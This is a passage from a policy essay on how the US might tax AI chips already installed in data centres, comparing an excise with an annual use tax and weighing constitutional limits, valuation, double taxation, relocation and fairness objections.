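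Later cases are less helpful. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Court treated taxes on personal property, which includes business equipment, as direct. The Sixteenth Amendment later exempted income taxes, but not property taxes, from the population rule.

In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the one-time tax on 30 years of foreign earnings as a tax on income. The Court described direct taxes as taxes on persons or property, and indirect taxes as taxes on activities or transactions. It expressly left open whether Congress may tax holdings or wealth without apportioning the tax among the states by population. An annual federal tax on the value of chips would invite a lawsuit on that question.

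For heavy trucks, Congress avoids the problem by taxing use. Section 4481 of the Internal Revenue Code charges up to $550 a year for using a heavy vehicle on public highways. The tax year starts on 1 July, and the owner of a truck first used later pays for only part of the year. Owners owe nothing on a truck that covers 5,000 miles or less on public roads. States ask for proof of payment before they register the vehicle. The same trucks are also subject to the 12% excise on their first sale, so Congress already combines a flow tax with a yearly one.

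The Supreme Court has accepted this approach before. In *Billings v. United States* (1914) it upheld a yearly tax on the use of foreign-built yachts. In *Bromley v. McCaughn* (1929) it explained that a tax on a particular use of property is an excise, which Congress need not divide among the states by population.

A federal chip tax could charge for each month that a company runs an accelerator in a commercial data centre. It should exempt chips that barely run. A tax on every chip, whether or not it ran, would look much more like a property tax. A fixed sum for each model and age would probably be safer than a percentage of market value. A use tax would not cover chips in storage, but the floor stocks tax could apply to them on the starting date.

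Taxes on receipts and electricity fall on sales and consumption, so they carry less legal risk. Wyden's minimum receipts might be an exception, because they depend partly on the cost of what a firm owns. The population rule limits only Congress, not state and local governments.

### Objections from owners

**Valuation.** Assessing chips at a set percentage of their original cost can produce values far from market prices. An 80 GB A100 that cost $25,000 five years ago now sells for about a third of that, but Loudoun County would assess it at 10% of its cost or less. Virginia law lets counties use percentages of cost or another method likely to determine market value, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *VA HB828* (2018).

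Resale creates another error. Owners in Loudoun report costs by the year they acquired the equipment, so a sale appears to restart the schedule. The first owner of an A100 in its sixth year would owe about $52 a year, but a buyer who paid $8,250 for it would owe about $205. A federal tax could avoid both errors by charging a fixed sum based on the chip's serial number and first delivery date. The sums would still be rough, but owners would know them in advance.

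**Double taxation.** A new chip in Loudoun would bear the 10% excise and another 6.6% in county tax over five years. A federal annual tax as heavy as the excise would raise the total to 26.6%. Congress should therefore exempt from the annual tax any chip that has already borne the excise or the floor stocks tax. It can't do much about county taxes, and the total would vary by location because states tax equipment so differently, as Walczak explains in *State Taxation of Data Centers*.

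Owners who have paid little tax so far have a weaker complaint about being taxed twice. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though that figure covers all their businesses.

**Moving abroad.** Lautz and colleagues say that Wyden's tax would leave out foreign data centres and could push investment overseas. The white paper explicitly leaves open how to treat foreign data centres serving American customers. The risk is greater for new data centres than for old chips. The owner of the chip entering its fourth year could save at most $800 by moving it abroad, and the chip would earn nothing in transit. The owner of a newer chip, after paying the first annual bill of $1,333, could avoid another $2,667 by moving it. An excise gives owners no reason to move a chip once they have paid it.

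Virginia's experience suggests that good connections can outweigh a few percentage points of tax. This is only partly reassuring, because the operators there were choosing between counties rather than between countries.

Taxing installed chips would change the rules after owners had already bought them. When Virginia's legislators threatened to repeal the data center sales tax exemption in 2026, Loudoun's Buddy Rizer said operators were rethinking their investments. Former congresswoman Barbara Comstock said "we've got to keep our word", according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

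This objection is strongest against a one-time levy, and against any tax on firms that have rented out their chips under multi-year contracts at fixed prices. Virginia had offered its exemption until at least 2035 in return for investment, but no federal law promised chip owners that Congress would never tax computing. An annual tax for future years isn't retroactive, and owners who dislike it can sell their chips. Congress could soften the change by giving a year's notice and letting owners with existing fixed-price contracts add the tax to the rent they charge.

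### When to replace the excise and when to add to it

A state or county that can lawfully tax property has good reason to choose an annual tax over an excise. It already values equipment every year, and an annual tax also covers chips bought before the tax began, so buyers have no reason to stockpile. The revenue is also less likely to disappear when sales stop. A national government without America's constitutional limit could make the same choice if it could accept less revenue in the first few years.

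The excise is the safer main tax for the US government, which could add a temporary use tax on chips for which the excise was never paid. At the converted rate, with purchases doubling every year, the use tax would raise about $3.5 billion over five years, including more than $2.9 billion in the first three. It would end on its own as owners retired the old chips.

The case for taxing installed chips depends on how fast computing capacity grows. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, untaxed chips will soon be a small part of the total, and a new set of returns and inspections would be hard to justify for the sake of fair competition alone. If growth slows, untaxed chips will matter for longer. Congress could pass the use tax along with the excise but have it take effect only if chip sales level off.

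A government that wants to slow AI would gain little from either version. The chip entering its fourth year brings in about $24,000 a year, and its owner would owe $533 in tax on it, so the owner would keep it running.
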